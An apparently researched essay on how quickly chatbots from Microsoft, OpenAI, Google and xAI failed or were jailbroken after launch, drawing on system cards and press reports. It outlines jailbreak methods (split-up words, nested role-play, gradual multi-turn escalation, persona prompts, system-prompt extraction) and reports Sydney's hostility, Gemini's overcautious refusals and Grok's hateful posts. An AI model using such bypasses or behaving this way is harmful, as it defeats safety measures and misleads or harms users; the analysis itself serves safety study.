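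Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had gone further the day before Schmidt's post. He wrote on Twitter that "this angle of attack was a genuine surprise", a remark that has circulated mostly through copies on forums and in newsletter comments. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* dates it to Sunday, 19 February. Parakhin went on to say that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any negative feedback "of this type". Semafor took him to mean the hostile replies, though "angle of attack" on its own sounds like a reference to Liu's prompt injection. In a follow-up preserved in the LessWrong thread, he said the markets were mostly India and Indonesia. He also said that his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible-AI issues.

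Gupta's complaint contradicts the claim that no such feedback existed. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases, according to Semafor. His surprise may well have been sincere, since the representative who handled the complaint hadn't understood it and there is no sign that anyone passed it on.

How much Microsoft could have learned from the complaint depends on which model Gupta was using. Parakhin said Sydney changed gradually, from a model Microsoft had helped to build to the best one OpenAI had produced. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Windows Central, Microsoft at some point tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account in court, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company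 prioritized product launches* (2026). Microsoft says the board did review GPT-4, which is compatible with Campbell's testimony if the review came after the test.

It is unclear whether that test had begun by 23 November. If it had, Microsoft received a written complaint about a model closely related to Bing Chat 11 weeks before launch, and the company's phrase "earlier models" was misleading. If Gupta was using an older model, the complaint was weaker evidence about the new one. But both models would then have had the same fault, which suggests that it came from something Microsoft kept, such as the dialogues it used for training. The LessWrong commenter suspected those dialogues for other reasons.

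### Why the tests missed the hostility

Microsoft did test for harmful replies, beginning with red-teaming of GPT-4 alongside OpenAI in the late summer of 2022. It also built a system for testing Bing's conversations in bulk, which Microsoft describes roughly as follows:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content.
2. A program played the part of a user and held these conversations with Bing.
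3. GPT-4 labelled the results, using guidelines that the experts had refined until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers.
4. Microsoft calculated from the labels how well Bing avoided harmful content.

The description dates from April 2023, so some of this may have come after the launch. Even if it was all in place beforehand, the system could find only the problems its designers had thought to look for. Microsoft's examples of problematic content include violence, self-harm, hateful speech and illegal activity. Sulky replies, arguments about the date and declarations of love to a married man don't clearly fit any of these categories. Microsoft also says it learned during the preview that very long sessions caused problems, which suggests that it hadn't simulated many long sessions before then.

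The hostile replies therefore reached the public mainly because testing missed them. Microsoft had also received reports of the problem, but nobody with the power to act seems to have noticed them. If the *Wall Street Journal* was right about OpenAI's warning, that judgement is too kind, because some people at Microsoft would have known that the model was prone to bizarre replies and launched it anyway.

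Microsoft's executives offered a more forgiving explanation. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing, telling Axios much the same. This is somewhat plausible, since Microsoft had built a search tool and hadn't fully foreseen that people would use it for entertainment or talk to it for two hours at a stretch, as a few did in the first week. Staff whose job was to check search answers might never have tried these uses.

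But Gupta ran into the failure during a limited trial by comparing a chatbot to a robot, so finding it didn't take rare ingenuity or millions of users. Once Microsoft had a program that could simulate a user, it could easily have had that program argue with Bing for 20 turns.

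## GPT-4 and GPT-5 were tested for months and jailbroken within days

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, five weeks after Microsoft opened the Bing preview with the same underlying model. OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 and training it to refuse harmful requests, but users posted ways around those refusals within about two days. For GPT-5, which launched on 7 August 2025, OpenAI used about eight times as many outside testers. Two security companies announced jailbreaks the next day.

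OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, with each model. The cards are a dated record of what the company said it knew about each model before the public could try it. Nobody has such a record for ChatGPT's first launch.

### Seven months with GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month to try to make it fail. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They tested early versions and later ones whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI's own staff attacked the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, after testing several similar versions. The company didn't say how many hours the testing took.

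OpenAI said that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a background in research or industry. They therefore probably concentrated on the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about. OpenAI seems to have picked them more for their knowledge of subjects in which GPT-4 could be dangerous than for their skill at getting around refusals, though the cybersecurity experts may have had both. One tester, Aviv Ovadya, wrote on Twitter that red-teaming was incredibly important but that he increasingly thought it "far from sufficient", according to Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*.

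OpenAI used the testers' prompts, along with prompts from ordinary users and from other models, to train GPT-4 to refuse more reliably. The new part of this training worked roughly as follows:

1. Staff wrote a set of multiple-choice rules for judging an answer. The choices included a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, an answer with forbidden content and a safe answer.
2. A copy of GPT-4 read each answer that the model in training produced and picked the choice that fitted.
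3. The model in training earned a reward for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful, and for answering requests that it knew to be safe.

OpenAI needed the second kind of reward because an early version had refused too many innocent questions. It also paid people to try to get around the refusals and rank the answers they got. By OpenAI's measurements, the finished model complied with forbidden requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5.

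OpenAI wrote that training on the paid attackers' data made the model more robust but "does not fully solve the problem of 'jailbreaks'", and that the model's underlying ability to produce harmful text remained. It also published two jailbreaks that worked on the launch version. One asked the model to answer every question twice, the second time as its own opposite. The other put a hostile character into the system prompt, which developers who build on the model can write. OpenAI called attacks through the system prompt one of the most effective ways to break the model at the time.

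Yudkowsky had suggested three months earlier that developers publish hashes of the attacks they knew about. Printing the attacks was simpler and proved the same thing. The printed attacks also support Christiano's view of the company, at least for this launch, because they show that OpenAI knew its model could be jailbroken and released it anyway.

### The first two days of GPT-4

According to *WIRED*, Alex Polyakov, who runs the security company Adversa AI, needed only a couple of hours to get past GPT-4's safeguards. That is how long he worked, so it is better evidence of the effort involved than of when the public first saw a result.

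The best-documented case is that of Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington who ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. On 15 March, the day after GPT-4 launched, he tried all of the roughly 70 jailbreaks on his site. In *Report #4* of his newsletter, he judged that only seven still worked well. Most of the others could get GPT-4 to swear or tell a mildly offensive joke, but it refused when he asked for something like instructions for a weapon. He had doubted OpenAI's 82 per cent figure but now thought it was about right.

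The next day he posted a new jailbreak that he said got around the filters "every time", with a screenshot of GPT-4 explaining how to hack into someone's computer. The method splits up forbidden words so the safeguards don't recognise them. In NIST's terms, it exploits a gap in the model's safety training. Albert (2023) said in *Report #5* that the post drew more than 1.4 million views and reached fourth place on Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers.

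The post is stamped 10:04 pm on 16 March, without a time zone. Albert wrote that it went out a few hours after that morning's newsletter, so the time is probably UTC, which would be mid-afternoon in Seattle. Either way, the interval was about two days. VentureBeat reported one day in its headline and "within days" in the article. The headline may have come from Albert's remark in the article that he took about a day to work out the method and generalize it.

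One could argue for one day, because Albert had described the seven surviving jailbreaks in a Twitter thread by Wednesday night, and a jailbreak is an exploit even if it isn't new. It is less clear whether many people saw the thread. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to one of Albert's posts at 6:19 pm on Thursday. He was probably responding to the older jailbreaks, since the new one appeared nearly four hours later, if both times are in the same zone. But only the later post is known to have spread widely, so two days is the safer figure.

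Albert credited the idea to Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech. According to Vice, Kumar came up with the jailbreak less than two days after GPT-4's release. But Albert said Kumar had tried to contact OpenAI about it weeks before the post, which would mean he had the idea before the launch. Perhaps Kumar found it on an earlier model and adapted it. If so, OpenAI might have learned of the technique in time, but as with Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney, there is no sign that the warning reached anyone who could act on it.

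Both students thought GPT-4 was harder to break than GPT-3.5. Albert told Vice that role-play, which had worked well on ChatGPT's release day, no longer worked on GPT-4. This was true of simple role-play, but two days after his first post he published two more jailbreaks that placed one fictional scene inside another, and he called them highly effective. In April, Metz found that an older role-play prompt, in which the chatbot plays a wicked accomplice, still occasionally worked on GPT-4.

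OpenAI reacted to the new attacks. When Vice tried Kumar's prompts a week after receiving them, the chatbot's answers had changed. A prompt that had produced an explanation of how to overdose on pills now produced one of how to recover from addiction to them. Another answer still opened with an attack on atheists but ended by recommending tolerance, which suggests the fix was rough. Requests in an unusual form remained a weak point for longer. In a later edition of the system card, OpenAI thanked Shane Jones, a software engineer, for finding that GPT-4 sometimes forwarded image requests written in Morse code that it refused in plain English.

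In his reply to Albert, Brockman wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models, and that the company was considering a bounty programme. Albert argued similarly in his newsletter that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find many more methods than ten researchers in a laboratory. Neither explained why the public needed to do this testing after the release instead of before.

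### What 5,000 hours of testing went into

GPT-5 has a router that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model, gpt-5-thinking, which works through a problem before it replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours attacking the system, an average of about 12 hours each. They gave priority to testing for help with planning violent attacks or with biological weapons, jailbreaks that reliably evade the safeguards, and prompt injection. They mostly tested the slower model, though OpenAI also tested the finished product from end to end.

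| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and security | Planning violent attacks | Not given | Rated gpt-5-thinking safer than its predecessor, o3, in 65 per cent of blind comparisons |
| Two outside groups | Prompt injection through services connected to ChatGPT | Two weeks | 47 findings, ten of them notable |
| Microsoft's red team | 18 kinds of harm | Several weeks, more than 70 experts and almost a million test conversations | Strong resistance to generic one-message jailbreaks; occasional success with longer, tailored attacks |
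| 19 people with doctorates in biology | Biological weapons | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which gave practically useful information |
| FAR.AI, a safety research group | The layers of safeguards | 80 hours over a week | No complete bypass that kept the answers good |
| Members of the public on Gray Swan, a platform for attacking models | Biological weapons | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports, about 1 per cent |
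| UK AI Security Institute | The layers of safeguards | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every layer |

OpenAI gave hours for only two of these campaigns, totalling 460, so outsiders can't tell how the rest of the 5,000 hours were divided. But biological weapons clearly received a large share of the attention, and OpenAI also built a special defence for that subject. One classifier checks whether a conversation with gpt-5-thinking is about biology. If it is, a second model checks the answer and can block it from the user. OpenAI says this second check would have blocked all three of the useful answers the biologists obtained.

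For most other subjects, the main protection was the model's own training, which OpenAI had also changed. It had previously trained models either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending heavily on what the user seemed to want, so a user who hid the purpose of a question could get a full answer. In its newer method, "safe completions", OpenAI assesses the answer itself, and the model learns to be as helpful as it can without giving dangerous detail.

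OpenAI then measured resistance to jailbreaks by inserting known ones into requests that the model ought to refuse. The scores in the system card are shares of safe answers. Turned round, they give the share of attempts that produced an unsafe answer:

| Subject of the request | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | GPT-5's fast model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
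| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

The fast model answers most questions, but it performed about the same as GPT-4o, the model it replaced. On violence, it failed about 50 times as often as gpt-5-thinking. The test also used only jailbreaks that OpenAI already had, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a model will resist new or reworked ones.

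OpenAI again acknowledged that weaknesses remained. It wrote that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak after launch, and that it was still patching the one the UK institute had used to get past every layer. It considered the risk acceptable because such attacks were hard to develop, users who tried repeatedly would be banned, and its bounty programme would help it respond to anything that became public. Microsoft's testers had also said that longer attacks tailored to the model would sometimes work, though they expected these to take a lot of effort and yield only moderately harmful answers.

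### Three jailbreaks within a day

Most of the jailbreaks that appeared after launch were of this kind. NeuralTrust and SPLX, two companies that sell security for AI systems, both published results on 8 August, according to SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025), so GPT-5's interval was one calendar day. Tenable, a larger cybersecurity company, says it also broke the model within 24 hours, but it published its account on 11 August (Tenable, 2025).

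NeuralTrust needed three messages to get GPT-5 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The attack introduces the subject through a harmless writing request, then asks for more and more detail within a story. No single message asks for anything forbidden. NeuralTrust had published the core of the technique, Echo Chamber, in late June, and added the storytelling for GPT-5. A month before the GPT-5 jailbreak, the company had needed two days to break xAI's Grok 4.

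Tenable got a recipe for the same weapon in four messages by posing as a history student and asking for more and more detail. SC Media compares this to Crescendo, a technique Microsoft researchers described in 2024. So both attacks used methods that were public before GPT-5 came out, and Microsoft, which had tested the model for OpenAI, knew about at least one of them.

SPLX ran more than 1,000 prepared attacks. One of the most effective broke up the letters of a request and disguised it as a puzzle, and SPLX said similar attacks had worked on Grok 4 and two Chinese models. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reprints part of a prompt that tells the model it is a different chatbot, much as ChatGPT's first users had done in 2022. GPT-5's reply was a cheerful offer to explain how to build a bomb. SecurityWeek shows only the start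 of the answer, and NeuralTrust removed the procedural details from its own examples, so outsiders can't judge how accurate or useful the instructions were.

Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reports that, overall, 89 per cent of SPLX's attacks succeeded when GPT-5 had no system prompt, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-5 fell to 43 per cent with a basic system prompt and 45 per cent with one that SPLX had hardened against attack.

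But the 89 per cent includes much that isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. SPLX also graded GPT-5 on "business alignment", which presumably means keeping to the job a company has given its chatbot. GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent on this without a system prompt, which is unsurprising because it had no description of the job. The safety score, which is more relevant to an ordinary user, was 13.6 per cent without a system prompt and 57.1 per cent with the basic one, according to SC Media. Even the higher score is far below OpenAI's own results, probably because the two sets of attacks differed. Neither set of results measures how often a typical person who tries to jailbreak GPT-5 will succeed.

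All three companies sell products or services that are easier to sell if people believe AI models are insecure, and an announcement the day after a major launch is good publicity. That is a reason to be careful with phrases like "nearly unusable", which SPLX applied to the model without a system prompt, but a weaker reason to doubt that the jailbreaks happened. The companies reported them separately, two described similar attacks, and OpenAI didn't dispute the results. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media only that the company takes steps to reduce malicious use and keeps improving its safeguards against exploits like jailbreaks.

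The system prompt took longer to come out, or at least to attract attention. On 12 August, *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that users said they had exposed it, including a list of banned wording, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. Three days later, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) showed that OpenAI also adds hidden instructions when developers use the model in their own software. The model gave Willison the current date even when he supplied his own system prompt. It strongly resisted revealing the rest, though another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted some of it. OpenAI had tested for such leaks before launch, as part of its tests of whether a model puts the developer's instructions above the user's. It reported that the fast model had got worse on these tests and promised a fix.

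### What the extra testing changed

OpenAI's larger testing programme didn't lengthen the time from launch to jailbreak, which went from about two days for GPT-4 to one day for GPT-5. The difference is too small to mean much, especially as the GPT-5 figure is based only on calendar dates. The people trying to break the models had also changed. Kumar and Albert were students, and Albert spent about a day working out his method after he found that most of the old jailbreaks had stopped working. By August 2025, companies were competing to break each new model first. NeuralTrust had a technique ready, and SPLX had a stock of attacks ready to run at launch. GPT-5 could therefore have been considerably harder to break than GPT-4 and still have been jailbroken as quickly.

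There is good evidence that some attacks became harder. In 2022 almost any indirect request had a chance of working on ChatGPT. About a tenth of the jailbreaks in Albert's collection worked well on GPT-4. OpenAI's success rates for known jailbreaks against GPT-5 are between 0.1 and 6.6 per cent, although the collections and the standards of success differ too much to compare directly. The successful attacks on GPT-5 also tended to be less direct, spreading the harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

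The general types of attack kept working, though. Albert split up forbidden words in 2023, and SPLX was still breaking up the letters of its requests in 2025. Role-play worked in some form on all of these models. OpenAI's testing and training made particular prompts fail and others less reliable, but users could still succeed by varying them, as one would expect from Christiano's account of ChatGPT.

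Microsoft's experts expected successful attacks on GPT-5 to take a lot of effort, but NeuralTrust needed three messages. One reason for the difference is that most of the work had gone into developing the technique, and applying it to another model took little effort. The two may also have attacked different models within GPT-5. Microsoft tested gpt-5-thinking, whereas NeuralTrust used gpt-5-chat, according to SecurityWeek. This appears to be the fast model under another name. If so, the most publicised jailbreak of GPT-5 targeted the model that had received less of the outside testing.

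The subject of the request also made a large difference. SecurityWeek calls the Molotov cocktail a common test of whether a jailbreak works, but instructions for one are not hard to find elsewhere. A question about one also wouldn't have triggered the special classifiers, because it isn't about biology. On biological weapons, people with doctorates needed about eight hours for each possible jailbreak they reported, and few of those were useful. This resembles the gap Davies found on another model. A day-one jailbreak for a Molotov cocktail is therefore poor evidence about whether the 5,000 hours improved the safeguards OpenAI cared about most.

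Testing can explain only part of the improvement between the two models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced models that reason before they answer, changed how it trains them to handle harmful requests, and added classifiers. These changes probably mattered a great deal, because OpenAI launched the fast and slow halves of GPT-5 on the same day, and one was far more resistant than the other to the same known jailbreaks.

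OpenAI kept to similar priorities for GPT-5.5, which it launched on 23 April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes red-teaming aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology. Nearly 200 partners also used the model before release and reported on how it handled real work. Their access counts as testing, so the interval for GPT-5.5 starts at launch.

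## Gemini's image failure took weeks to spread, and later jailbreaks took minutes

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced images that embarrassed the company in response to ordinary requests, whereas GPT-4 and GPT-5 had failed when people deliberately tried to break them. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini answered historical requests with pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and that it also seemed to refuse to draw white people. The feature had been public for almost three weeks before these pictures spread, far longer than it took for failures of ChatGPT, Bing Chat or GPT-4 to spread.

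### From 1 to 22 February 2024

Google announced image generation for its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024 in *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, a post for readers in the Middle East and North Africa. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, written on 23 February, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) said that the feature had launched "three weeks ago" and had included images of people. His account confirms the launch date to within a day.

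Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February as part of a broader update, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). The pictures went viral in the week of 19 February, Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google stopped the chatbot from drawing people on Thursday 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Raghavan apologized the next day.

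The pictures therefore became widely known 18 to 21 days after launch. It is unclear who posted the first influential one, and it may have been online for some time before it spread, so it was posted at most 21 days after launch. Counting from the renaming would give 11 to 14 days, but people were already using the product before Google renamed it.

### A safeguard that caused the failure

Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the mistakes of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, so it tuned it to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

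This tuning suited a request for people walking dogs, but it made no exception for requests where a range of people was plainly wrong, such as a Viking crew. Separately, Raghavan blamed the refusals on the model becoming "way more cautious than we intended" over time and starting to treat harmless requests as sensitive. He didn't say whether Google had tuned Imagen 2, the model that drew the pictures, or the way the chatbot passed requests to it.

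Google's safeguards failed by doing too much, whereas ChatGPT's had been too weak, so strengthening Google's would have made the pictures worse. The case still counts as an exploit in the same loose sense as Bing Chat's argument about the date, because Google intended neither the false pictures nor the refusals. Some users presumably asked for pictures of Nazi soldiers to embarrass the company once they knew what would happen, but they didn't need a jailbreak or any other skill.

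### Why it took so long to spread

A small audience is a poor explanation for the weeks it took Gemini's image failure to spread. The Decoder reported that Google limited the feature to adults and left out the EU, the UK and Switzerland, but that still left most of the world, and the feature was free, unlike image generation in ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself was still several days from reaching a million users when people found half a dozen jailbreaks on its first day.

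A better explanation for the delay is that hardly anybody was looking. People who test chatbots for fun usually ask for forbidden content, which doesn't include pictures of Vikings. Most ordinary requests for pictures of people would have produced the variety Google intended. A user who got one strange Viking could have blamed the usual unreliability of image generators. The refusals were even harder to recognise, because a user had to request pictures of several groups and compare the results.

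Some users may have noticed the problem early but had too few followers to make it news. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney similarly sat on a Microsoft forum for 89 days. Google's renaming of the chatbot may also have given people with larger audiences a reason to try it again. Posts from before 19 February could help separate these explanations. Many complaints with few readers would suggest that the problem lacked someone prominent to publicize it, while an absence of complaints would suggest that nobody had been looking.

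Another possibility is that the chatbot refused less often at first, so there was less to notice. That would fit Raghavan's phrase "over time" if he meant the weeks after launch, but he could equally have meant the period of development. It wouldn't apply to the historical pictures, because he traced those to tuning that Google did when it built the feature.

### Twenty pictures would probably have been enough

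Testers could have found both problems without attacking the chatbot at all. Three simple checks would have covered them:

1. Ask for people from times and places whose population is well known, such as a Viking crew, and look at the results.
2. Write pairs of requests that differ only in the group they name, such as a Black teacher and a white teacher, and compare how often the chatbot refuses.
3. Repeat both checks after every change to the system, and at intervals after launch.

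Testers would have needed few requests to find the problem. If a fraction *p* of requests for historical images go wrong, independently of one another, the chance that *n* requests all look fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Google hasn't published *p*, but if one request in five had gone wrong, a tester who tried 20 would have had about a 99 per cent chance of seeing the problem. At one in twenty, 60 requests would have given a 95 per cent chance.

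More of the usual red-teaming might not have helped, because red-teamers mostly try to get a system to produce what it should refuse. Testers needed to check how the new safeguard affected innocent requests. OpenAI had already had a related problem with an early version of GPT-4, which refused too many harmless questions.

Raghavan didn't describe the testing Google had done before launch, so Google may have skipped these checks or run them and launched anyway. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. The following week Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", in a note that NPR reviewed and Michigan Public (2024) quoted. Both promises suggest Google thought its earlier testing had fallen short.

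### Five minutes with Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. AIM Intelligence, a Seoul start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses, later said it had jailbroken the Pro version in five minutes. The claim first appeared in South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper and reached English-language readers through Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025), published on 1 December. Business Today's *Gemini 3 gets jailbroken in minutes, teaches how to make smallpox virus* (2025) repeated it on 5 December.

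AIM spent five minutes attacking Gemini 3, but it could have done so at any point in the 13 days between the model's release and Android Authority's article. The five minutes also probably leave out the work of developing the technique, as with NeuralTrust's jailbreak of GPT-5.

Somebody else had almost certainly jailbroken the model sooner. In *Gemini 3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Pliny, a prolific pseudonymous jailbreaker with a large online following, had jailbroken it "right away, but that happens every time". Mowshowitz gave no date and didn't say how far the result spread. If it spread widely, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro was probably a day or two at most, and AIM's better-known claim came well after the first exploit.

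### How much of AIM's claim holds up

According to Android Authority, the AIM team got Gemini 3 Pro to give what the team called "viable" instructions for producing the smallpox virus. The team then had the model make a slide deck mocking its own failure, followed by a website with instructions for making sarin gas and homemade explosives. If a single technique produced all of this, it was close to a universal jailbreak.

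But as Gizbot pointed out, AIM hadn't published its prompts or full results, so outsiders couldn't fully check the claim. Android Authority asked Google for comment but printed no reply. No outside group is known to have reproduced the result.

Given Davies's work at the UK AI Security Institute, a quick jailbreak is plausible, but getting answers about smallpox in five minutes is surprising. His team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' newest models and five hours for others, including one model that took five hours to answer questions about biological misuse. If AIM's figure is accurate and the answers it got were useful, Google had protected Gemini 3 Pro's most dangerous knowledge much less well than at least one other developer had protected its own model's.

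It is more doubtful whether the answers were useful. Before launch, Google had experts try to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information but generally lacked the detail and novelty to help people with modest resources. On biology, the experts found that it mostly saved time by summarising public material. Google had an interest in this conclusion, as AIM did in the opposite one, but outside testers working on chemical and biological risks found much the same. They thought the model could even set back people with little technical training. AIM very likely got past the refusals, but there is no good evidence that the instructions would have worked.

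Davies's results don't really support AIM's argument that models are advancing too quickly for safety measures to keep up. Across the models his team tested, scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which he credits to their developers' engineering work. His evidence suggests that weak safeguards on a capable model reflect its developer's priorities.

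### What Google knew about Gemini 3 Pro

Google had acknowledged the general weakness at launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks and describes them as "improved compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro but still an open research problem". The other risk was that the model's behaviour might get worse over long conversations, a problem Microsoft had learned about from the public's use of Bing Chat.

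On paper, the testing was extensive. Specialist teams from outside the development group attacked the model by hand, alongside automated attacks. Independent groups used their own methods, and one sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. But the independent groups tested a similar earlier version, and Google relied on its own measurements to conclude that the final version was not materially more capable.

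Google disclosed much less about the results than OpenAI had for GPT-5. It wrote that internal and external teams continually tested its safeguards against both universal and narrow jailbreaks, but it didn't name the outside groups or say what share of attacks succeeded. Its automated safety scores show only the change from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Text safety improved by 10.4 percentage points, which could mean that violations fell from 12 per cent to about 2, or from 60 to about 50. Mowshowitz complained that Google repeatedly withheld key information, and he took the missing numbers as a sign that they were bad. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since large companies also withhold flattering details out of habit.

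Outside results suggest that the omissions mattered. Mowshowitz quotes Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, as finding Gemini 3 Pro worse than the GPT, Claude and Grok models on several safety measures, including jailbreaks and help with biological weapons. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research group FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all the requests, including ones to promote mass murder and torture. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied 35 per cent of the time on the same topics, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

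This is hard to reconcile with Google's claim of improved safety, or with the low rate of overtly harmful answers that its outside testers found on extremism. The groups may have made different requests, counted different answers as harmful, or tested different versions. But FAR.AI had published an earlier round of the same research in August 2025, three months before Gemini 3 came out, so Google could have run a similar test before launch. A result near 100 per cent would have been hard to miss.

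### Gemini in 2026

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with its own model card. The model's ordinary safety scores were about level with its predecessor's, and it reached no new warning thresholds for severe risks, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Later that year, Google listed jailbreaks among the known limitations of two smaller models. It wrote in *Gemini 3.6 Flash* that it was continually working to improve resistance to them and had recently strengthened its safeguards, and it repeated the sentence word for word in *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

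Google took a more cautious approach with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it gave the model first to people who defend computer systems against attack (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google chose these users through its Fairwind Program and let them work without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). This limited preview couldn't have revealed much about jailbreaks, since the users had few safeguards to get around. It is also unclear when the general public could first use the model, so any interval from launch to jailbreak has an uncertain start.

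Google described its approach to Gemini 4 Argon's safety on 13 October in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The Gemini 3 Pro report had covered safeguard testing in a few general sentences, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about four pages on how the company measures the severity of jailbreaks and the model's resistance to them. Those pages treat cyberattacks separately from chemical and biological harm, and other sections cover independent testing in both areas.

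No established outlet is known to have reported a dated public exploit of Gemini 4 by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the model resisted exploitation, because jailbreakers often post their results on social media without press coverage, and Pliny's success with Gemini 3 Pro is still hard to date.

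## Grok launches show three different intervals

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it in an app or by tagging it in a post on X, Musk's social network. In July 2025, an update to Grok's instructions led to antisemitic posts in less than 16 hours. A security company jailbroke the next model, Grok 4, within two days of its release later that week. A year later, a prolific jailbreaker claimed to have jailbroken Grok 4.5 within hours.

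| July 2025, Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that his team has significantly improved Grok |
| Sunday 6 to Tuesday 8 | xAI changes Grok's system prompt several times |
| Monday 7, about 11 pm | A code update adds old instructions to the bot on X |
| Tuesday 8, morning | xAI notices bad replies |
| Tuesday 8, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables the bot |
| Wednesday 9, late | xAI releases Grok 4 |
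| Friday 11 | NeuralTrust publishes its jailbreak of Grok 4; xAI explains the antisemitic posts |

### Sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, sometimes without provocation, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed an update, made at about 11 pm the night before, to code that runs before the model receives a post. The update accidentally added a block of discarded instructions to the language model's input but didn't change the model itself.

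The company then tested the instructions separately and identified three that caused the trouble: not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. As a result, when a thread already contained hateful posts, Grok tended to write hateful replies. Microsoft had given a similar explanation for Bing Chat's hostility, although Bing Chat was matching the tone of one user in a private conversation rather than that of a public thread.

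xAI's full statement, which a Dutch web page titled *Groks instructies* reproduces, says that staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The first ones therefore probably appeared within 13 hours of the update, and the interval can't be much more than 16 hours, because xAI then disabled the bot. As with Tay, which also ran for about 16 hours, an offensive reply was a public post as soon as the bot made it. The time since launch is much longer. The bot presumably ran on Grok 3, which had come out about 20 weeks earlier.

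Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) appeared at 6:08 pm Pacific time, about 19 hours after the update. The Decoder reported that Grok answered only with images or not at all for a while, and that xAI had deleted only some of the posts.

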